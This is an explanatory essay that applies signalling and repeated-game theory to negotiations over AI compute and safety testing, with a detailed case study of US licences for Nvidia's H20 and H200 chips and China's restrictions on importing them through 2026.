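# Signalling and commitment-testing in negotiations over AI compute and joint safety testing

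## How signals, concessions and tests of commitment work

Since October 2022, when the United States first imposed broad restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, governments and AI developers have bargained over access to compute and access to AI models. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Access to models means especially pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its release. The same parties negotiate repeatedly, and none of them can know directly what another will concede, enforce or abandon, so they infer it from offers, refusals, threats, suspensions and matched pledges. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied this kind of inference since the 1950s, and they developed most of their tools to study job markets and military crises.

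### Why parties bargain over chips and model access

According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, progress at the frontier of AI depends on concentrating specialised chips in very large data centres. Chips are physical objects, so an exporter can count them and a customs officer can stop them at a border, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can copy them without limit. A few companies dominate supply. The American company Nvidia sells most of these chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest features. The few governments with authority over these firms can therefore grant, delay or refuse access. They can also grant it in part, by allowing ten thousand chips instead of twenty thousand, or last year's design instead of this year's. This suits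 bargaining, because each side can give a little and wait.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification, the means by which one party checks that another is complying, into three tasks: locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that the results of model evaluations are authentic. Being able to count chips helps with the first task but does little for the other two, because nobody can tell from outside a building what the machines in it are computing.

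A developer keeps an unreleased model on its own servers, so outside testers can see it only if the developer consents or a law compels it. A developer that consents still decides which version the testers get, for how many days, and with which safeguards switched off. Governments do have some legal power over models. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American developer Anthropic took its Claude Fable 5 model offline within days of launch, after the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it by letter. But the power to restrict who may use a model is separate from the power to test it, which governments have mostly had to negotiate for.

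### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government that is bluffing can threaten to cut off chip exports unless a rival changes course, just as a government that means it can. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains that a defender cannot believe a challenger's claim of toughness, because if it believed every such claim, weak challengers would make the claim too. Theorists call a statement cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by making it, so even an honest assurance over dinner is cheap talk.

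Cheap talk can still carry some information. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) builds on models in which it does so when the parties negotiate over several issues, even where talk about any one of them alone would be uninformative. The intuition is that a government that names chips as its first priority also admits that tariffs come second, which weakens its bargaining position on tariffs. Sustained contact also helps. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about powerful AI, describes diplomatic assurances as noisy evidence with some value, and most useful as a channel for arranging stronger measures.

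A costly signal is a statement or act that reveals something about the sender because an insincere sender would lose too much by making it. Senders use such signals for two purposes that are easily confused. One is to show resolve, the sender's willingness to accept losses rather than give way, as when it threatens to stop chip sales. The other is to reassure another party that the sender will not exploit that party's restraint, as when it promises not to race ahead while a rival pauses. The classic theory deals almost entirely with resolve, and parts of it fail when applied to promises of restraint.

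### Four ways to pay for a signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sinking costs. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits him with separating commitment, which changes what the sender will later want to do, from signalling, which only reveals what the sender already wants. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two kinds differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of signal, of which Fearon had named two. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

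Tying hands means making a promise or threat that harms the sender only if the sender later breaks it. If a developer publicly commits to testing its models and then skips a test, its customers, staff and regulators can hold the broken promise against it. Political scientists call such penalties audience costs, which depend on an audience that notices the breach and minds. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

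A sunk cost is an expense the sender incurs at the start and cannot recover, whatever happens next. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner give the example of large investments in facilities for testing AI systems. These are not quite pure sunk costs, because a testing facility remains useful to its owner. Quek makes the same point about troop mobilisation, the textbook example, because mobilising also raises the chance of winning and draws in audiences at home and abroad.

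An instalment cost commits the sender to continued payments after the signal. CSET includes sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres in this category, and interprets Anthropic's early decision to delay the release of its Claude model in the same way. Quek gives the example of a nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. The weakness of this kind of signal is that the sender may never make the later payments. Quek notes that a promise of instalments may then need some form of tied hands to make the payments believable.

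A reducible cost is one that the sender bears at the start and can later recover in part, depending on what it does. Quek's cases come from crises, such as President Kennedy's evacuation of the families of American personnel from Guantanamo in October 1962. The evacuation imposed an immediate cost but reduced the cost of fighting a war if one came. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner suggest investment in more interpretable AI models, which costs money early and may earn it back. This example fits loosely, since a developer might recover the money whether or not it kept its promises. Patell and Guest offer a closer fit for reassurance, in which a state places assets in escrow with a third party and gets them back only if it honours its commitment. They add that this kind of escrow is far from what governments usually do.

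In the AI literature, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner define a costly signal too narrowly, by the penalty the sender suffers if it backs down. Taken strictly, this definition covers little besides tied-hands signals, because a sunk cost falls on the sender whether or not it backs down.

Quek tested how well these mechanisms work on people in four survey experiments in December 2017, with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory held by Country Z, and that the threat had cost X nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each experiment used a different kind of cost. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

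| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, average credibility was slightly lower with a small cost than with none, though the difference was not statistically significant. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. Instalments did worst, with no statistically significant gain over a costless threat even at the high level. It is safer to compare cost levels within a mechanism than to compare mechanisms, because the averages in the zero-cost column range from 3.11 to 4.45. X incurred no cost in any of those versions, so the wording alone must have affected the ratings. In the sunk-cost experiment,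 54 per cent of participants found a costless threat credible. The participants were members of the public judging a threat between two fictional countries, so the results may not carry over to a trade ministry judging a promise about chips.

Theorists disagree about how much honesty a costly signal guarantees. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models mobilisation as doing both at once, and finds that bluffing becomes possible again. Most moves over compute are mixed in this way. A government that bans a chip sale costs its own firms revenue and also changes what its rival can build.

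Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, makes the more basic objection that states rarely tie their hands at all. He argues, mainly from Cold War crises, that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war and so prefer commitments that leave them a way out. If he is right, we should expect AI agreements to be full of exit clauses, which release a party under stated conditions such as a rival's failure to reciprocate. These clauses make a promise easier to sign, but the other side learns less from it.

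### When a signal separates sincere from insincere

The exact condition comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2, and pays each what it believes they produce. Schooling to level y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with schooling of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't enrol if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* is above 1. More productive workers enrol if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* is below 2. Schooling therefore sorts the workers perfectly when y* is between 1 and 2, even if it teaches them nothing.

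In general, a signal separates sincere from insincere senders if an insincere sender would lose more by sending it than they would gain by being believed, while a sincere sender would lose no more than they would gain. If the loss is too small, insincere senders will send the signal too, and if it is too large, sincere senders won't send it.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer wants a rival to believe that it will keep to a shared safety standard, so that the rival slows down too. Being believed is worth 10 to a sincere developer and 14 to an insincere one, which would gain from the rival's delay and also from cutting corners on safety. The developer can invite outside testers in. If it gives them full access, it loses 4 in staff time and delay, whether or not it is sincere. An insincere developer also has a 60 per cent chance of being caught and losing 20, which is an expected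 loss of 12. With a brief, limited test, the loss in staff time and delay falls to 2, and an insincere developer's chance of being caught falls to 30 per cent, which is an expected loss of 6.

| Move (invented numbers) | Cost if sincere (gain 10) | Cost if insincere (gain 14) | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Brief, limited test | 2 | 8 | Both |
| Full access for testers | 4 | 16 | Only the sincere |
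| Payment of 12 into a safety fund | 12 | 12 | Only the insincere |

In the bottom row, the payment costs every developer the same, but the insincere developer has more to gain. Only that developer finds the payment worth making, so a generous donation becomes a sign of insincerity. Patell and Guest reach a similar result for a state that expects AI to give it overwhelming power. An aggressive state has more reason than a restrained one to buy time, so it will match any sunk or instalment cost, and a later gain in power can undo a promise that seemed to require a large sacrifice when the state made it. The method in the third row works because discovery hurts only the developer with something to hide.

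Most signals in real negotiations probably miss the strict condition but still convey some information. In an example from Slantchev's lecture notes, victory in a crisis is worth 10 to the challenger, and escalating reduces a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11. The weak challenger never escalates, because even victory would leave it at −1. If escalating reduces its payoff by only 7, victory would leave it at 3, so it sometimes bluffs. If half of all challengers are tough, Slantchev's formula implies that weak ones escalate a quarter of the time, and a defender who sees an escalation raises its estimate that the challenger is tough from 50 to 80 per cent.

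The condition is hard to check because it compares what the sender gave up with what the sender stood to gain by being believed. An observer can often estimate what a move took in lost sales, delay or staff, but the sender's potential gain is usually private.

### Why repetition matters

Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. Job seekers pay for schooling partly because they have no record to point to, whereas states and large developers do have one. When the same parties expect to meet again, a party that breaks a promise can lose everything it would have gained from later rounds, and nobody has to put money down in advance.

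The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two parties either keep a deal, say by staying under a compute limit and sharing test results, or break it. Each gets R = 3 if both keep it and P = 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that party gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, breaking the deal is better whatever the other side does. Suppose instead that the rounds have no fixed end, and that the discount factor δ is the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. Each party promises to keep the deal until the other breaks it, and threatens to break it in every round after that.

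Keeping the deal for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which sums to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it now brings T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). A party keeps the deal if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.6, keeping the deal is worth 7.5 and breaking it 6.5. At δ = 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7, so the deal fails.

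The discount factor, δ, reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Parties that value the next round at 90 per cent of this one, but think it only half likely to happen, have a δ of 0.45, which is too low. Elections and dismissals matter because they affect that chance. Patell and Guest point out that signalling models treat a state's character as fixed, while in practice both the people in charge and their aims change, so a promise that was credible from one administration may not be from the next.

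Slow detection also raises the threshold. If a cheat can collect T for two rounds before the other side finds out, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.71. Verification therefore changes which deals are possible, even if it never catches anyone. A larger payoff from cheating has a similar effect. If T is 11, the threshold rises to 0.8.

A known end date does the most damage to cooperation. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both parties break the deal. Both can foresee this, so neither gains by behaving well in the second-to-last round, and they break it there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in theory cooperation never starts. In laboratory games with a fixed number of rounds, however, people often cooperate until near the end. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt about whether the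 other player is strictly calculating is enough to keep cooperation going for a while. Even so, any truce with a fixed expiry date gives the parties a reason to break it early. A truce that they may renew is more likely to hold, provided each believes that renewal depends on its conduct.

Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. It is also an equilibrium for both parties to break the deal in every round, since neither gains by being the only one to keep it.

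### Small encroachments and small concessions

Permanent defection is too severe a threat for a minor breach. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a party can exploit this through salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to provoke punishment. His example is a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and is soon swimming without having taken any single step that a parent would call disobedience.

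Suppose, using invented numbers, that the defender loses 1 point from each small step and 5 points from punishing a step. Ignoring each step is sensible at the time, but after ten steps the defender has lost 10 points. With chips, the steps might be a slightly faster processor under each new licence, or a few more machines in a data centre than the permit allows.

Each unanswered step also works as a commitment test, a move that shows whether the other side will keep a promise or carry out a threat, even if nobody intended it as a test. Small steps are also easy to disown, because the encroaching side can blame a shipment on a clerical error or say a subsidiary acted without permission. The defender can respond with a small counter-move, which increases the other side's losses from its last move or reduces its gains. It can also announce in advance that it will add up the steps and punish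 the total. Both replies require someone to count the steps, so both depend on verification.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it means to lower tension, then makes a small concession without waiting for one in return. It says beforehand what it will do, does it on schedule, makes the act easy to check, and invites the other side to reciprocate in whatever way it likes. If the other side does, the next concession is larger. If the other side takes advantage, the initiator responds firmly but in proportion, then resumes making concessions. It keeps enough strength to defend itself at every stage.

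The best-known historical case began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did the same. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said his country would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed that month to set up a direct communications link, signed a partial test ban with Britain in August, and agreed on American wheat sales in the autumn. In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode the Kennedy experiment and took it as support for the idea that small gestures can start a chain of larger ones.

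The 1963 test-ban treaty is weak evidence that conciliatory gestures work. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before the gestures began, the Soviet Union's quarrel with China became public that summer, and test-ban talks had been going on since 1958. Any of these might have produced the treaty without the gestures. The opening moves on testing and bombers also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and missiles were already replacing bombers.

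Laboratory experiments are better controlled but less like statecraft. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues had people play prisoner's dilemma games against a programmed opponent. Players tended to cooperate more when the opponent announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out than when it competed or copied their last move. The subjects were mostly students, and they risked only a poor score.

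The strongest theoretical criticism comes from the separating condition. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued from a formal model of reassurance that a gesture reassures only if it gives up so much that a state bent on exploitation would not make it. Osgood wanted the first steps to be small and safe, but an exploiter will give away 1 if it expects 3 in return. Quek's finding that low-cost signals mostly leave credibility unchanged supports this criticism, although he tested threats, not promises. A defender of Osgood could answer that the steps grow until an exploiter is no longer willing to take the next one. That seems right, but it means that the evidence of intent comes mainly from the later, larger concessions, and that an early exchange of courtesies provides almost none.

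### Reading a move

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns against assuming, as the discussion so far has, that signals are deliberate. Others can read anything an AI developer visibly does as a signal, even if the developer had no message in mind. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that not all signals are intentional, and adds that companies may assess costs differently from governments.

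In a hypothetical case, a government suspends a round of joint model testing that it had agreed with a rival, two weeks before trade talks. The suspension may be a signal, meant to show the rival what it stands to lose. Officials may have wanted it for its own sake, perhaps because they feared that the tests would leak secrets. Or the government may be divided, and its security ministry may have prevailed over its trade ministry for two weeks.

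Different evidence supports each explanation of the suspension. If it was a signal, the government's negotiators should have told the rival, at least privately, what it must do for the tests to resume, and they should resume once it does. If the government wanted the policy for its own sake, there is usually evidence from before the talks, such as draft rules, budget lines or complaints from officials. The government would also keep such a policy after the rival made concessions, and would have adopted it even if the rival could never have found out. Signs of a divided government include ministries contradicting each other within days, an order issued without the rules needed to apply it, or a policy reversal that follows a resignation or a court judgment when the rival has done nothing.

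The most useful evidence of what a signal meant is what the sender did after the other side responded. Later explanations are less reliable, because an official whose ban achieved nothing has good reason to claim that it was meant as leverage. More than one interpretation can also be true, as when a ministry bans a chip for security reasons and negotiators later find that they can offer to lift the ban in exchange for something else.

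A rival can learn something from an act that the sender did not mean to convey. Even if a suspension began as a bureaucratic accident, the rival can see whether its own protests have any effect, so the suspension can serve as a commitment test that nobody designed. Analysts should first establish what the act was, when it happened, what losses it caused and what reply it drew. A claim about the sender's purpose then needs separate evidence that would not exist if either of the other two readings were correct.

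## The Nvidia H20 and H200 licences: an American concession that Beijing restricted

### The H20 in 2025

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts how the United States introduced its first controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later to cover chips that Nvidia and other designers had built to fall just below the limits. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip for Chinese customers that stayed under the new limits. The H20 was slow at calculation compared with Nvidia's other products, but it had fast memory, which suits inference (running a finished model rather than training one).

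On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. The next day the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer that the H20 had been a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Nvidia later reported that the government had published no regulation to put the payment into effect.

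Beijing treated the offer with suspicion. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden means of tracking a chip or shutting it down remotely. Nvidia denied this. Bloomberg reported on 12 August that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. According to the Financial Times, some officials had taken offence at a television interview in which the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In the quarter to late October 2025, H20 sales were about $50 million of Nvidia's $57 billion total revenue.

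Before the larger offer came, Washington had imposed a licence requirement, within about three months promised to grant the licences, and then named a price. This gave Chinese buyers reason to think that Washington could withdraw a licence as quickly as it had granted one. Beijing had also shown that it would discourage purchases that its own companies wanted to make.

### Trump approves the H200

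On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200. He had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea less than six weeks earlier. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the terms allowed sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. Trump wrote that Xi had "responded positively", but this was a second-hand account of a response that did not commit China to anything.

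After Beijing refused the H20, Washington offered the H200, which has more than six times the computing power. American export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H20 scores about 2,400, the H200 about 15,800, and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, about 36,000.

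It is less clear to whom Trump was conceding. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington and Beijing negotiated the arrangement, and that it followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) credits the deal to Huang and Trump. Trump's announcement named no Chinese concession in return. If the request came mainly from Nvidia, Beijing's later coolness was less of a snub than it seemed, because Beijing had not asked for the concession.

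In a letter to Lutnick on 12 December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a press report that suggested another motive for the approval. White House officials had reportedly studied CloudMatrix 384, a computing system from the Chinese company Huawei, and found that it performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system built on Blackwell chips. Officials who believed this would have thought they were giving away little, since China could soon do without the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, later defended the sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Both arguments make the approval a poor signal of goodwill, because a government with no goodwill would have had the same reasons to sell.

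### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule, which took effect on 15 January. The Bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial, meaning that it refused them unless the exporter showed good reason for an exception. It now reviews applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000, which covers the H200 and the MI325X but not the B200. Exporters must also meet several conditions.

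Some of the licence conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making more for China will not take up factory capacity that American orders need. According to the Financial Express, shipments to China and Macau also may not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity that goes to US customers for domestic use. American users should therefore always hold more of these chips than Chinese users obtain by this route.

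An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to verify their performance and security. This lets the government check that a shipment contains the licensed product and not something faster. It also requires the chips to enter the United States, which they would otherwise have no need to do, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia cannot avoid the detour by shipping directly, because applications to export the same chips from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington notes in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

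Routing the chips through the United States makes the 25 per cent charge possible. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a fee on chips leaving the country would have invited a legal challenge. The government instead put a 25 per cent tariff on chips entering the country. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The tariff raises revenue but does nothing for security. If Nvidia passes the cost on to buyers, the tariff also makes the H200 more expensive relative to Huawei's chips, which works against Kessler's stated aim.

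Buyer screening is meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese military and other buyers the United States would refuse to supply. The Chinese purchaser must have procedures for checking its own customers, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that the rule requires safeguards on remote access, since a company can rent out computing power without moving the chips. Screening is probably the weakest of the conditions. American officials can count chips at a laboratory in the United States, but once the chips are running in China, the officials depend largely on what the buyer tells them.

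Case-by-case review also lets the government stop at any time, since it can refuse the next application without breaking a promise. This fits Reiter's argument that leaders prefer commitments with a way out. Congress gave Beijing another reason to doubt that the licences would last. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast of Trump's own party, voted 42–2 to advance a bill restricting such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A Chinese company that spent a year fitting its software to Nvidia's chips could not be sure it could buy more the next year.

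### How many chips reached China

On 24 February a Commerce Department official told the committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten Chinese companies had American clearance to buy the chips, but none had been delivered. On 14 July Kessler told the same committee that "very few shipments" had taken place. The South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals* described these as the first deliveries.

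By then the obstacle was Chinese permission to import. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and that Beijing wanted them to put Chinese processors first for inference. The first import approvals followed in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received chips under case-by-case import licences, though most of what each company's American licence allowed had to stay outside the mainland. The United States was also deciding on exports case by case.

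CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, also a Reuters report, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. A single source told Reuters that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

On 19 November, Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release US licence records that are normally confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), put the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at "more than 879,000". Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* gives the exact figure in the records as 879,868. That figure covers AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's,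 for the period from December 2025 to May 2026, so it is not a count of H200s. It also counts approvals, not shipments, and the orders that Mathur lists were still marked "not shipped".

| Stage | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from the US, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Licence records, Nvidia and AMD |
| Approved by the US in that period | 879,868 | Licence records, Nvidia and AMD |
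| Beijing's reported limit, July 2026 | Under 200,000 | The Information, H200 only |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people, H200 only |
| Obtained by several large firms | About 10,000 each | One unnamed person, H200 only |

Washington approved about a quarter of what the two companies asked for. The licences allowed Nvidia to sell 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. If these three are among the firms that obtained about 10,000 each, Beijing let in roughly an eighth of the chips the United States had cleared for them.

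The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 apiece, those chips would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that total covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H200. Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before mid-July. Most of the stock may still have belonged to Nvidia or a distributor, some of it may have come through other channels, or the two sources may have overestimated. The 600,000 figure is less reliable than the licence records, but the evidence that Beijing held back large imports doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

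### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia's aims have differed from those of both governments. It has pressed Washington for years to let it sell in China, but the Trump administration never granted its request to sell Blackwell chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang argued in an interview in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He may well have believed it, but Nvidia also stood to profit from sales to China, so his claims about the national interest need support from someone with less to gain.

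On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life, some of which concerned a woman under US investigation for possibly helping to smuggle chips. The day before Kress spoke, the administration had tightened its rules on chip exports to several other countries and on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. On the day of the halt, Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls.

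Nvidia may have halted shipments for commercial reasons, since chips were piling up in Hong Kong and Beijing was refusing large imports. The reason may instead have been political, since the company had just lost its loudest advocate for Chinese sales and Congress was asking where its chips had gone. The timing fits the political explanation, but the commercial pressure had been building for months and would have justified a halt without any scandal. Stopping also cost Nvidia little, because the licensed Chinese sales made up about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. The company could easily give that up to calm its critics in Washington, so the halt shows little about how it would behave if Beijing opened the market.

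Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. According to Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China ‘spy’ affair row*, the board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no risk to national security. In *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, Tatlow (2026) writes that Huang appears to have the blessing of the US security services, and possibly of White House officials who want stricter chip controls, and that Nvidia may now be more tightly bound to American technology. Tatlow infers this from the wording of a press release. Whether shipments resume under Huang would be better evidence, because China's import limits were the same before and after his eleven days away. Members of Congress responded by calling for the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop legally exported chips from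 being redirected to China, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026).

Whatever its cause, the halt gave Beijing evidence about the reliability of American supply. Licensed shipments had begun by July despite the 42–2 vote in January. Nvidia announced their end within a week of a change in its own management, although no one had announced that the US government had withdrawn a licence. Chinese officials who had warned against relying on American suppliers could now cite the halt as an example.

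### Why Beijing held the chips back

China's planning and industry ministries did not respond when Reuters asked about the imports, so their motives must be inferred from what Beijing allowed. If the aim was to protect Chinese chipmakers, we would expect Beijing to keep Nvidia out where domestic chips were good enough, let it in where they were not, and maintain these limits whatever Washington offered. The rules reported in July fit this closely, since they admitted the H200 for training, where Chinese alternatives still lagged, and steered inference towards domestic processors. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that limited imports ease the strain on Chinese firms while the country completes its move to domestic chips (FDD, 2026). Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that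 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had said even before the January rule that China was "rejecting" the H200.

A large set of orders counts against this explanation. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Beijing admits those cards, it will give Nvidia a much bigger share of the market than the H200s in Hong Kong represent, in a class of chip that Chinese firms can match more easily. But the orders may not lead to imports. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies to stop buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. Whether Beijing admits the new cards will be a good test of how far the protection of domestic chipmakers explains the limits.

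If Chinese officials had thought that an American agency could disable or monitor the H200, we would expect them to have kept it away from China's most valuable AI work and demanded inspections before admitting any. Instead, they let it in for training models at some of the country's largest technology companies. The backdoor allegation of 2025 may still have been sincere for government and military systems, where officials objected most strongly to the H20. American policy has also sustained this suspicion. The January rule requires each chip to pass through a laboratory in the United States for security tests, and some American lawmakers want exported chips to report their location. Both measures reassure Washington about where the chips go, but a Chinese security official could reasonably see them as opportunities for tampering or surveillance.

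A more plausible reason for distrust is that the United States could cut off sales. A company whose engineers write their software for Nvidia's chips would then find it expensive to switch, and Lutnick had described that dependence as the goal. This worry leads to much the same policy as protecting domestic chipmakers, which is to ration imports for urgent needs and promote Chinese hardware for everything else, so the import figures don't show which motive explains the limits. Reuters' sources attribute them to reluctance to rely on American technology, and the record of licences granted, priced and abandoned since April 2025 is a reason for that reluctance.

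There is little evidence that Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips, though Trump had given it some reason to try. In August 2025 he said he might allow a version of Blackwell with 30 to 50 per cent less performance, and the H200 offer in December followed Beijing's rejection of a weaker chip. But a government seeking a better offer should ask for one and keep refusing the H200 until it gets an answer. Trump said after meeting Xi in October 2025 that they had not discussed Blackwell, and Nvidia is the party known to have lobbied for it. Beijing then began to admit H200s in August 2026, when the administration had offered nothing better. Chinese companies certainly want Blackwell chips, since sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server by late October. This demand is weak evidence of the government's strategy, because the same companies wanted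 the H200s that the government kept from them.

The remaining possibility is that Beijing meant to show that chip licences would win the United States little in trade talks. The refusal was costly enough to be a credible signal, since the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) and Chinese developers bore that expense. But a government sending such a signal would normally tell its rival, at least privately, what might change its mind. Beijing gave its instructions to Chinese companies, made little public comment, and loosened the limits slightly in August without any reported American concession in return. This counts against the signalling explanation, though private messages between negotiators could still emerge and change that judgement.

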